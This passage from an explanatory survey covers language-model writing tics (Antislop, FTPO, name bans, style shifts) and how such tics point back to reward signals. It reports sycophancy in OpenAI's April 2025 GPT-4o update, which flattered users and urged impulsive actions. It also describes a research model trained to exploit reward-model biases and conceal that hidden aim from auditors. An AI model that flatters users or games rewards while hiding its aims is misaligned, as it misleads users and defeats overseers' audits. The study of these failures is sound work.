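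Their alternative, the Antislop sampler, waits until the whole phrase has appeared:

1. The model writes as usual, while a program checks the text for banned patterns and keeps a record of the probabilities at each step.
2. When a pattern appears, the program deletes it and returns to the position of its first token.
3. It lowers that token's probability and picks again from the plausible candidates.
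4. If the same token wins anyway, the program lets the phrase through and stops checking that position, to avoid an endless loop.

The new probability depends on a strength setting, $s$, between 0 and 1:

$$p_{\text{new}} = p_{\text{old}} \times 10^{-10s}$$

At $s = 0.2$ the probability falls a hundredfold. Suppose a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving and the model has written "The art of". *Antislop* gives an example in which the next word is "Tapestry" with a probability of 0.99 or "Mural" with a probability of 0.0005. The ban lowers "Tapestry" to 0.0099, which is still about twenty times the probability of "Mural". The sampler ignores any token less than a tenth as likely as the most likely one, so it drops "Mural" and keeps "Tapestry". In a sentence about "a rich tapestry of cultures", the probabilities might be 0.5 for "tapestry" and 0.2 for "mixture". The ban would then lower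 "tapestry" to 0.005, and the sampler would choose "mixture".

This soft ban handles legitimate use fairly well. At a strength of 0.4, the sampler removed about 90% of banned patterns from ordinary stories but still allowed a phrase when the prompt required it. At full strength it removed all of them, and the writing score rose slightly above the original model's. The sampler can also search for sentence frames. Rules for the "not X, but Y" family reduced its frequency to zero in Qwen3 4B, a small model that had used it heavily.

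The main drawback is that the sampler is slow, because it may go back hundreds of times in one answer. With 1,000 banned patterns, it produced text 69% more slowly, so the same text took about three times as long. With 8,000, it was 96% slower, and the text took about 25 times as long. Paech and colleagues call these worst cases, since few users need such long lists. The sampler also needs the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide.

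### Training the ban into the model

Paech and colleagues avoid the delay by using the sampler's corrections as training data. Their method, Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO), adjusts the model only at the point where a banned phrase would begin. In one example, the text so far is "Once upon a time, Princess", the rejected next token is "Elara", and the accepted ones are "Madelyne", "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde".

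Let $y_r$ be the model's score for the rejected token and $y_c$ its score for an accepted one, before the model converts scores to probabilities. Training reduces

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} = \frac{\sum_{c} w_c \ln\left(1+e^{\,m-\Delta_c}\right)}{\sum_{c} w_c}, \qquad \Delta_c = y_c - y_r$$

Here $m$ is the target lead of an accepted token over the rejected one, and the weight $w_c$ shrinks to zero as the token reaches that lead. The default is 2, so training stops favouring an accepted token once it is about seven times ($e^2$) as likely as the rejected one. Two further terms penalise changes to the scores. One applies to the accepted and rejected tokens only after their scores have moved by some amount, and the other keeps the scores of the rest of the vocabulary close to their original values.

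In one run, the scores of rejected tokens fell by 3.93 on average and those of accepted tokens rose by 1.23, while the scores of other tokens moved by only 0.26. Together, the first two changes would multiply the odds of an accepted token over a rejected one by $e^{5.16}$, or about 170.

The restraints are necessary, but they can be too tight. When Paech and colleagues effectively disabled the automatic stop, the model avoided 98% of the banned patterns, but its writing score fell from 67.8 to 19.6 and it began repeating single words. When they tied the accepted and rejected tokens too closely to their original scores, the model avoided only 56% of the banned patterns.

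They also compared FTPO with direct preference optimisation (DPO), trained on the same pairs. DPO adjusts only one alternative at a time and has no automatic stop.

| Gemma 3 12B | Banned patterns removed | Writing score | Long-story score | Variety of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 |
| FTPO, 2,000 patterns | 92% | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101 |
| FTPO, 8,000 patterns | 83% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95 |
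| DPO, 2,000 patterns | 82% | 63.0 | 36.6 | 91 |
| DPO, 8,000 patterns | 81% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 74 |

FTPO removed 89% of 1,000 banned patterns from Mistral Small but only 66% from Llama 3.3 70B. Llama was prone to repetition after preference training, so the researchers retrained less of it. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored the writing, not human readers. They should detect garbled or repetitive text, but they may share the preferences that produced the tics. Accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 59.0% to 55.9% with 2,000 banned patterns but was unchanged with 8,000, so the small drop does not seem to grow with the number of bans.

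### Filtering the data and changing the reward

Developers can filter a tic out of the examples that the next model learns to imitate. OpenAI did this with creature words, and a developer could do the same with the stories behind Elias and his lighthouse. The more common the tic is, the more data this removes. If a fifth of the example answers contain an em dash, deleting them all would discard many good answers. Replacing each dash with a comma keeps the answers but leaves some sentences badly punctuated.

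A filter can also miss variants of the phrase, and it doesn't change the reward. If responses containing the phrase still get a higher reward, training can make it common again in each generation.

Changing the reward addresses the cause of the tic, but it requires new training and can have side effects, because a reward usually influences more than one habit. Wu and colleagues cite two warnings. OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model excessively validating, which the company's standard evaluations and preference signals missed, and OpenAI later withdrew the update. Ibrahim and colleagues trained five models to sound warmer, and the models' error rates on consequential tasks rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, though their standard benchmark scores held up. A developer that changes the reward for tone should therefore also check accuracy.

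### Why a ban invites substitutes

Suppose a model often opens with praise and has three interchangeable ways to do it. "Great question!" makes up 60% of these openings, "Excellent point!" 30% and "Love this!" 10%. If the developer bans the first and nothing else changes, each remaining share is divided by the 40% that is left:

$$\frac{0.30}{0.40} = 75\%, \qquad \frac{0.10}{0.40} = 25\%$$

The model praises users as often as before. A count of "Great question!" would show complete success.

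How much praise remains depends on where the developer intervenes. Suppose the reference model opens 10% of its answers with praise, and a reward for friendliness multiplies the odds of praise by nine, which raises it to 50%. The formula for reinforcement learning then gives these shares of all answers:

| Intervention | "Great question!" | "Excellent point!" | "Love this!" | No praise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
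| None | 30% | 15% | 5% | 50% |
| Swap the first phrase for another as the model writes | 0% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 50% |
| Forbid the first phrase in training, keep the reward | 0% | 21.4% | 7.1% | 71.4% |
| Withdraw the reward, ban nothing | 6% | 3% | 1% | 90% |

Forbidding "Great question!" in training reduces praise more than swapping the phrase does, because some answers that would have used it now contain no praise. The other two phrases still become more common than before. Withdrawing the reward for praise makes all three phrases rare without a ban, although "Great question!" does not disappear.

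The calculation assumes that the remaining options gain in proportion to their existing shares. Near-synonyms probably gain more than that. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* predicts that a ban on "shimmer" would increase the use of "glimmer", but leaves the test to future work.

The Antislop results don't show whether substitutes appear, because the suppression figure counts only the patterns on the banned list. Paech and colleagues' program can run further rounds to catch slop that emerges after the first bans, but their published settings for the 2,000-pattern run allowed no additions in the second round. Vocabulary variety, an indirect check, stayed between 95% and 101% of its original level in Gemma after FTPO, so the model did not simply replace the banned patterns with a handful of others.

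### After Elara

Character names allow a more direct test, because one name can replace another without changing the rest of the sentence. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* collected 44,782 stories in four languages and measured the chance that two characters picked at random from a model's stories share a name. If name $i$ occurs $c_i$ times among $N$ characters, this "Slop Ratio" is

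$$SR = \frac{\sum_i c_i(c_i-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

If four of ten characters are named Elara and the other six all have different names, the ratio is $12/90$, or 13%. The measure doesn't require a list of bad names, so it also detects new favourites. The researchers divided the ratio into a part due to each model's old favourites and a part due to all other names.

Without restrictions, the average ratio was 7.3%, nearly all of it from old favourites. After each model received a list of its 20 most common names to avoid, the old favourites' contribution fell to 0.2%, but that of other names rose from about 0.3% to 1.4%. With its list, Gemma named 44 characters Hemlock. The copy of Gemma that Paech and colleagues had trained with FTPO received its own list and named 51 characters Fitzwilliam.

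The researchers call this the balloon effect and write that the new names concentrate "just as heavily". But their averages show that the new names were less dominant than the ones they replaced. Total repetition fell by more than three quarters, and the most common name's share of characters dropped from over 20% to 8%.

The substitute names were also stranger. The share of characters whose names appear in official birth records fell from 52% to 20% in English stories and from 43% to 9% in German ones. The ban created a new problem in Llama 3.3 70B, which had used proper names in only 12% of its stories. Once it received a list of names to avoid, it named 78 characters Zorvath and 73 Zephyrine.

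The study's own remedy keeps count. The model first writes the story with placeholders, then suggests five sets of names and gives each a probability, $\hat p_i$. A program adds up how common the names in each set have been, $s_i$, both in the model's unrestricted stories and in the current run. It then picks a set with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{\hat p_i\,e^{-\lambda s_i}}{\sum_j \hat p_j\,e^{-\lambda s_j}}$$

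This is frequency-dependent selection against common names, like the preference that Newberry and Plotkin measured among parents. The program supplies the record of past use that a language model lacks. Without the penalty ($\lambda = 0$), Qwen 3.5 kept using Elara for 9% to 12% of characters throughout a run of 209 stories. With the penalty, Elara disappeared during the run, though another invented name, Kaelen, settled at 4% to 6%.

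A stricter version, which rejects any set containing a name that has reached 2% of characters, reduced the average ratio to 0.4%. Most of the improvement came from the placeholders and the request for several options, which reduced the ratio to 0.8% with no penalty. The method uses 3.3 times as many tokens as ordinary generation. Three readers, one of them a study author, compared stories written with and without the method. They judged the method's names more natural in six of the eight pairs where a majority had a preference, which is too few to rule out chance.

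Phrases would be harder to handle, because replacing one may mean rewriting the sentence. The researchers did count story openings, and found that general instructions to avoid clichés left the openings about as repetitive or made them more so. In one case the most common opening rose from 32.5% to 53.8% of stories. The FTPO copy of Gemma repeated English openings half as much as the original, but its most common Spanish opening did not change.

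### From 2024 to 2026

Over several generations, one whole style may replace another. Rudnicka and Juzek provide the best evidence, because they gave the same prompts to 2024 and 2026 models. Each model wrote about 1,000 texts on each of four topics. For the texts on health misinformation, the researchers measured how often each model used the 150 most frequent words, then looked for the combination of words that varied most between samples.

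That combination accounted for 37.6% of the variation and separated the models almost perfectly by period, although the calculation did not use dates. The 2024 models used words such as "individuals", "information", "significant" and "promoting" more often, while the 2026 models used more of "because", "truth", "real", "is", "not" and "but". Rudnicka and Juzek describe this as a shift from formal, noun-heavy prose to direct and argumentative prose. The one exception, Mistral Nemo, was in the 2026 group but wrote like the earlier models, which supports the pattern because it dates from mid-2024.

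Contractions show how much models still differ within a period.

| Model | Group | Contractions per million words | Negative ones, such as "don't" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 1,085 | 242 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2024 | 2,550 | 29 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2024 | 5,502 | 80 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2026 | 1,236 | 723 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2026 | 1,564 | 1,358 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2026 | 30,612 | 14,549 |

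Newer models did not always use more contractions overall. Llama 3.1 70B used more contractions than four of the six models in the 2026 group did. The use of negative contractions differs much more clearly between the periods, since only one 2026 model used fewer than GPT-4o, which used the most in the 2024 group. Part of that rise may only be models writing "don't" instead of "do not". But "not" is also more typical of the newer models, so they probably negate more often.

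More frequent negation and use of "but" would fit a spread of the "not X, but Y" frame, although word counts cannot distinguish an empty contrast from a useful one. In classical rhetoric, epanorthosis means withdrawing a statement to replace it with a stronger one. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) applies the term to this habit and cites a large study in which post-trained models differed more from human writers in grammar and rhetoric than base models did. Post-training could therefore have contributed to both the older formal style and the newer argumentative one.

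A habit can grow in one developer's models while another developer nearly eliminates it. Claude Haiku 4.5 opened 46% of its texts with a safety disclaimer, more than the earlier Haiku did, while the rate in OpenAI's models fell sharply, to 0.2% in GPT-5.4 Mini.

Differences in size complicate the comparison. GPT-5.4 Mini is a small model in its generation and GPT-4o was a flagship, so only the two Haikus are a close match within a commercial line. The newer models also write longer answers. This does not inflate the counts directly, because the researchers compared equal samples of 10,000 words, but longer answers may include more advice or argument, which calls for different words. About 16% of GPT-5.4 Mini's texts on health misinformation reached the length limit and stopped early.

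Rudnicka and Juzek gave every model the same generic system prompt, so app prompts cannot explain the changes, which must come mainly from the models themselves. They suggest that developers may buy text from the same suppliers, which would move all their models in a similar direction.

The comparison therefore shows one style declining as another spread, but not that removing the old one caused the new one. In a true substitution, the new form does the same job as the old, so "Excellent point!" can replace "Great question!" but "because" does not replace "individuals". A better candidate is the change from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o mini, when "delves" became much rarer and "underscores" much more common. The two words have different meanings, but both make scientific prose sound weighty. OpenAI changed much else between those models, so even this case is only suggestive.

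### Complaints about the newest models

For models released since September 2026, most of the evidence is anecdotal. Wu and colleagues found a Hacker News post from 22 September whose author thought GPT-6 Astra's wording was denser and harder to read than that of earlier GPT models. The author suspected that OpenAI was saving tokens, but supplied no full prompts or answers. A Chinese reviewer found that the same model wrote precise fiction when given a set of writing instructions, but repeated explanations and ideas in a popular-science text written without such instructions.

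Anthropic acknowledged a similar problem in its own models. Wu and colleagues report that, on the release page for Claude Opus 5.5, the company responded to users' complaints about opaque phrasing and jargon and promised answers that reach the main point sooner. One user on X complained of Opus 5's roundabout prose and pet terms and found Opus 5.5 clearer. A user of the Chinese site Xiaohongshu also found the new model's prose less recognisably artificial after a day. Neither post included a complete prompt and answer, so the posts show only that some readers noticed an improvement.

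Users have made related complaints about other developers' models. On the Chinese forum V2EX, users criticised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for coined expressions and convoluted syntax, and users of the programming tool Cursor complained of forced rhythm and strained metaphors in Grok 4.7. These threads have few independent commenters, and satisfied users have less reason to post.

The November prompt for Opus 5 is stronger evidence that the problem was real in that model, because Anthropic decided it was worth an instruction. The prompt asks for short, direct sentences instead of "compressed or clever phrasing". Opus 5.5 was already available by then, so Anthropic was using a prompt to correct the problem in the older model after announcing an improvement in the newer one.

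These complaints differ from those of 2024, which were often about padding and inflated vocabulary. One possible explanation is that developers began to reward brevity. A reward for shorter answers also favours coined labels and missing explanations, because they save words, just as a ban on one phrase favours its substitutes. Ren and colleagues saw a version of this when a strong preference for concise answers made Llama 2 less helpful. No developer has confirmed this explanation for the 2026 models. Researchers could test it by giving readers answers with the same content at different lengths and measuring how long readers take to understand each one.

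## What can a tic tell us about the reward signal behind it?

If a phrase opens 1% of a base model's answers and 9% of the finished assistant's, something in post-training probably made it more common. A likely cause is a reward that favoured the phrase, or favoured something that usually came with it. Developers seldom publish their reward signals, so a way to infer them from tics would be useful to outsiders.

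### Turning the formula around

The odds formula for reinforcement learning gives a tic's share after training, $x$, from its share in the reference model, $x_0$, and the extra score $\Delta$ for answers that contain it. Solving for the score gives

$$\frac{\Delta}{\beta} = \ln\frac{x/(1-x)}{x_0/(1-x_0)}$$

At 1% the odds are 1/99, and at 9% they are 9/91, which is 9.8 times as high. The natural logarithm of 9.8 is about 2.3. If reward alone caused the rise, answers with the phrase scored about $2.3\beta$ more than equally good answers without it.

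Outsiders don't know $\beta$. If it was 0.1, the advantage was 0.23 points, and if it was 0.05, the advantage was 0.11. Reward models are usually scaled so that the odds of preferring one answer to another are $e^{\Delta}$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in reward. On that scale, the answer with the phrase would be preferred 56% or 53% of the time, respectively. The frequency of a tic is therefore a poor guide to the size of the error in the reward.

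The formula also produces a number when no reward existed. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) point out that any two models can be treated as the "before" and "after" of some training, and a reward calculated from the ratio of their probabilities. They did this with Google's Gemma 2 as "before" and Meta's Llama 3.2 as "after", although Llama was not made by training Gemma. For the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the calculated reward was highest for "Freedom" and almost lowest for "Love".

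Very rare words make the raw ratio misleading, so the researchers weighted it by the average of the two probabilities, $p$ before and $q$ after:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,\ln\frac{q}{p}$$

By this measure, a word that goes from 1% to 9% counts 10,000 times as much as one that goes from one in a million to nine in a million. To test the measure, the researchers made a copy of Gemma favour ten words associated with authority, using SFT, which trains a model to imitate examples. The weighted ratio recovered those words better than the alternatives they tried. Because this training involved no reward, the result shows that a method for inferring rewards from a model's output can succeed even when there was no reward to infer.

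### Other causes of the same rise

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the most serious alternative to reward as an explanation for a tic. If 9% of the example answers open with a certain phrase, a model that imitates them well will open about 9% of its own answers with it, regardless of what is rewarded later.

Inheritance mainly affects the size of the estimate. If the habit passed fully from one generation to the next and the same reward acted on both, an advantage of $1.14\beta$ each time would be enough to raise its rate from 1% to 9%. The newer model might even have copied the habit from the older one without any such reward. A system prompt can also produce a tic in one product.

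Loss of variety in training is harder to spot. A preference for familiar text, or the reuse of answers sampled at a low temperature, raises every probability to a power $\gamma$ and rescales it, which favours common wordings. Suppose the phrase opens 1% of answers and 990 other openings are used in 0.1% each. At $\gamma = 2$, the phrase's share becomes

$$\frac{0.01^2}{0.01^2 + 990 \times 0.001^2} \approx 9.2\%$$

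The rise is the same as before, although the phrase's only advantage was that it started as the most common opening. Comparing the other openings can distinguish the two cases. If one of them was twice as common as another before training, it stays twice as common under a reward for the phrase alone, but becomes four times as common with $\gamma = 2$.

### What reward models turn out to favour

Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by testing reward models directly. They mostly study open ones from smaller developers and research groups. In early 2025, Christian, Kirk and colleagues noted in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* that no major lab had released its own reward models.

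They had ten open reward models score every possible one-token answer to the "greatest thing ever" question, about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma 2. Two reward models from the same developer gave their top scores to quite different words. One scored "love" and "felicity" highest, and the other "freedom" and "opportunity". The first also gave a high score to "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own.

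The high score for "sonder" shows that a reward model can strongly favour an obscure word, as a reward-based explanation of "delve" would require. But common words generally scored higher. All ten reward models showed this pattern on a similar question about the "best thing ever". Common words also tend to be more positive, and after the researchers controlled for this, the pattern remained clear in only two of the ten models for that question, but in five for "greatest" and eight for "worst".

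They also compared the reward models with people, using a website where about 12,500 users had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and concepts. Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree, and is 0 for unrelated rankings and 1 for identical ones. It averaged 0.29 between the reward models and the users, and 0.55 between pairs of reward models. The users were not a representative sample, and they saw pictures that the reward models did not.

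Most tics occur in long answers, which are very different from single words. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested whole answers for five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattering agreement and vagueness. For each feature, GPT-4o rewrote an answer to each of 100 questions to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the result to remove the exaggeration. The two rewrites formed a pair, so traces of rewriting could not favour either answer. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the scores of four reward models, all trained on the same public collection of preferences.

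Across reward models and features, the scores conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases, rising to more than half for jargon and vagueness. Reward models heavily favoured lists, but people liked them about as much. A chatbot's frequent use of lists may therefore reflect human taste, while its jargon may come from an error in the reward model.

Such an error may arise from the training data. The researchers checked 2,500 pairs of answers for these features. When only one answer had jargon, people had chosen it 54.4% of the time, and when only one had a list, they had chosen it 65.5% of the time. In ordinary answers, jargon may come with expertise or detail. In the matched answers, where little else varied, the five features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's. The reward models had learned to favour features that, on their own,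 people slightly disliked.

A reward model can also have biases before it is trained on any ratings, because developers usually build it from an existing language model. In a 2026 study, Christian and colleagues trained reward models from Llama and Gemma on identical preference data. The Llama-based models favoured words such as "success", and the Gemma-based ones favoured words such as "friends". With about 77,000 comparisons, the difference narrowed during the first third of training and then persisted. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons. The study concerned words for human values, but a base model's bias toward "crucial" could presumably carry over to a reward model in the same way.

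*RewardExplainer* (2026) examined 50 pairs of answers scored by one reward model and identified six suspect preferences, including one for redundant elaboration and one for polished or prestigious language, which is close to what people complain about in "delve". *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) planted the opening "Sure, here is the response:" in training data. A standard reward model became clearly less accurate, which suggests it had learned to rely on the phrase.

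Surface features can also be good predictors of quality. *UNMASK* (2026) searched a benchmark of preferred and rejected answers for features that predict which answer was preferred. On safety questions, the strongest predictor was an apologetic refusal, with an odds ratio of 161, presumably because refusing was the right response to many of the requests. A reward model trained on such data could learn to favour apologies in general. According to *SteerRM* (2026), many reward models do little better than chance on the hardest questions of a benchmark that controls for style.

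### Too long, then too short

Developers have tried to correct the best-known of these preferences, the one for length. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had an incorrect answer and two correct ones, one concise and one padded to an average of about 477 words. The incorrect answers and the concise correct ones averaged under 190 words. An older reward model picked the correct answer far more often when that answer was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, did the opposite and more often preferred a short wrong answer to a long right one.

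This gives some support to the suggestion that rewards for brevity contributed to the compressed prose of some 2026 models, but the support is indirect because the test used open reward models on mathematics.

Fein and colleagues also found a preference for the styles of particular language models. They measured how much more probable each of 4,800 answers was under one language model than under others, and correlated this with the answer's reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in size, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some combinations. Training on a reward alone could therefore pass one model's mannerisms to another.

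### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Praise is the most instructive case, because OpenAI has described both the habit and the rewards that probably produced it. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more flattering. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the model validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

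OpenAI scores answers during reinforcement learning with several reward signals, and the weight of each affects the result. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and to the freshness of the data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also believes that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

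A made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal scores praise 0.3 points lower than no praise, and the signal from users scores it 0.4 points higher. With all the weight on the primary signal, $\Delta$ is −0.3. With half the weight on each, it is +0.05. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the reference model praises users in 10% of answers, praise falls to 0.6% under the old weights and rises to 15% under the new ones. Someone comparing the two releases would calculate an advantage of $3.5\beta$ for praise, but the new reward favours praise by only $0.5\beta$. The other $3\beta$ comes from removing the old penalty.

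OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. The model did well on the company's standard tests of behaviour, but none of the tests that could affect the release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also tried the model with a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. But the update had trained the model partly to win approval, so a trial that measured approval was unlikely to expose the problem.

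Some expert testers had said the model "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded positively, and later called that decision wrong. Willison (2025) considered this the biggest mistake, since the company had put the results of automated tests and user trials above its experts' judgment.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release.

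This account makes user approval a very plausible cause, but OpenAI presented it as an early assessment and did not report retraining the model without the new signal. Restoring the old version reversed all the changes at once, so it could not show which one mattered. There may also have been a problem before the April update. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025) reports that in March company leaders were already receiving puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

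### "You're absolutely right!"

Claude's best-known stock phrase is much less well explained. Feedbagel's *Bug Report* reproduces a user's complaint that Claude, in version 1.0.51 of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, says "You're absolutely right!" or "You're absolutely correct!" in a sizeable fraction of its responses. In the case the user found most egregious, Claude had asked whether to go ahead and remove something, a question that can be answered without making any claim that could be right or wrong.

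The user suggested reinforcement learning, a new system prompt or deleting the phrases. Only the first would address a faulty reward, and Anthropic does not seem to have said publicly whether there was one. The habit may have come from raters who liked the phrase or from example answers that contained it. Programmers also correct an assistant often, so in some cases it would just be acknowledging a mistake. A useful count would therefore separate replies to valid corrections from other replies.

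*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* suggests another possible source. Its example of a flattering answer begins with "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" People chose the more flattering answer about half the time, and the four reward models chose it somewhat less often. But when Bharadwaj and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges, these models chose it about 75% to 85% of the time. A developer that used such a model to score answers in training could reward this kind of opening far more than human raters would. No public evidence shows that Claude acquired the phrase this way.

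### A habit without its own reward

A model can also pick up habits from what it has learned about rewards. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues taught a model that reward models have 52 biases, all invented. One was that reward models score recipes higher for including chocolate, even where it is unsuitable. The researchers trained the model to exploit some of these biases, and it also exploited others it had only learned about.

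The biases held back from that training included a supposed preference for colour words in Spanish answers. An investigator who noticed the colour words and looked for a reward that favoured them would find none. The investigator would learn more by considering the many odd habits together, because they all served a general aim of pleasing reward models.

The researchers then trained the model to conceal this aim and challenged teams to discover it. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) recounts that not every team succeeded, even after tens of hours of work. The paper offers a quicker first check, which compares the scores a model gives to tokens on ordinary text before and after training. It lists the tokens whose scores rose most at each position, and then counts which tokens appear on the most lists. The paper recommends using 1,000 passages, the first 30 positions of each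 and the top 100 tokens per position.

They tried the method on an open reconstruction of the experiment built on Llama 3.3 70B. The most frequent tokens, which included "chocolate" and the programming language "Kotlin", pointed to at least a third of the 52 biases. The colour words appeared with Spanish and multilingual passages but not with English web text. The method can therefore detect a tendency before the model expresses it in an answer, but the results depend on the choice of text. It also detects topics that a model learned from training documents, such as cake baking, so it shows what changed but not why.

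Marks and colleagues built their model to have this aim, and nobody has shown that an ordinary tic arose in the same way. Their experiment mainly shows that post-training can strengthen a habit without a reward specific to that habit.

### Testing a suspected reward

A developer can test the inference properly, starting by counting the phrase in the base model, after SFT and after each later stage, with the same prompts and instructions throughout. Juzek and colleagues compared how base and instruct models continued abstracts, but only the instruct models received a message telling them to reply with just the continuation. Some of the measured difference could come from that message.

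The next step is to score matched answers with and without the phrase, preferably rewritten twice as in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the phrase rose from 1% to 9%, answers with it should score 0.23 points higher on average. A much smaller advantage would suggest that the phrase spread along with some other quality, or that this reward did not cause the rise. If human raters judge the pairs instead, the developer needs about 600 choices to have a good chance of detecting a 56% preference.

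The effective $\beta$ is usually uncertain, but the developer can test many phrases at once without knowing it exactly. If rewards alone made the phrases more common, their changes in log-odds should be proportional to their score advantages. A phrase whose log-odds rose much more than its advantage predicts needs another explanation.

A substitute for retraining that takes less compute is to generate many answers to each prompt, select the one with the highest score and check whether the phrase is more common among the selected answers than among all the answers. Fein and colleagues did this for length, with 64 answers to each of 512 prompts. They also corrected the reward models by removing the part of their internal activations that distinguished long answers from short ones. This reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.10 to 0.04. The same kind of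 correction did not work well for agreement with the user, because it also reduced agreement when the user was right.

The decisive test is to retrain the model from the same starting point without the suspected reward. The developer should also repeat the original training with a different random seed to measure how much the tic's frequency varies by chance.

| Finding | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
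| The base model already uses the phrase as much | Pretraining text |
| The rise occurs during SFT | Example answers, perhaps from an earlier model |
| The rise appears only with the app's instructions | The system prompt |
| The phrase raises the score in matched answers and becomes rare after retraining | A reward for the phrase itself |
| The phrase does not raise the score in matched answers but still becomes rare after retraining | A reward for something that comes with the phrase |
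| The phrase remains common after retraining | Another reward, loss of variety or a habit of the reference model |

No developer seems to have published all these steps for any tic. OpenAI's audit of the Nerdy reward came closest, but the company did not report testing matched answers or retraining.

Correcting a reward model can create new errors, so the developer should check other features too. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained their reward models on extra pairs of answers in which the one with the unwanted feature always lost. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattering agreement, which the models had not favoured too much before retraining.

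### Early warnings or harmless quirks?

Some observers see tics as early warnings. Tics are easy to notice, and the process that amplifies a slight preference for a word can also amplify a slight preference for something worse. The GPT-4o episode is the best evidence for this view. Testers were uneasy about the model's tone before OpenAI recognised that the model was also encouraging anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI later wrote that the testers' impressions "were hinting at something important" that its measurements had missed.

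The opposite view is that most tics are harmless and reveal little about serious faults. An em dash does not mislead anyone, and a reward that slightly favours it can still measure accuracy well. OpenAI's investigation of the goblins found a reward whose effects had spread beyond its intended setting, but the company reported no problem more serious than the mentions of creatures.

Serious faults can also exist without any tic. Fein and colleagues tested reward models on questions that each could answer correctly when the user made no suggestion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models sided with the user in 24% to 63% of cases. A language model trained on such a reward could agree with users' errors in varied prose. Faults may also be concentrated in a few subjects. Willison (2026) quotes an Anthropic analysis of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance.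 Sycophancy appeared in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. The classifier was designed to detect undeserved praise and giving way when challenged, and counting "You're absolutely right!" would measure only part of that behavior.

To settle the disagreement, researchers would have to trace a representative sample of tics to their causes and see how many came from rewards that also did real harm. Nobody has done this, and the well-known cases are a biased sample because people tend to investigate the tics that bother them. For now, a tic is a good reason to examine a reward but weak evidence that the reward is seriously faulty, and the absence of tics doesn't show that a reward is sound. Developers with limited time should probably examine phrases that praise or agree with the user before punctuation, since a reward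 for pleasing people can conflict with telling them the truth.
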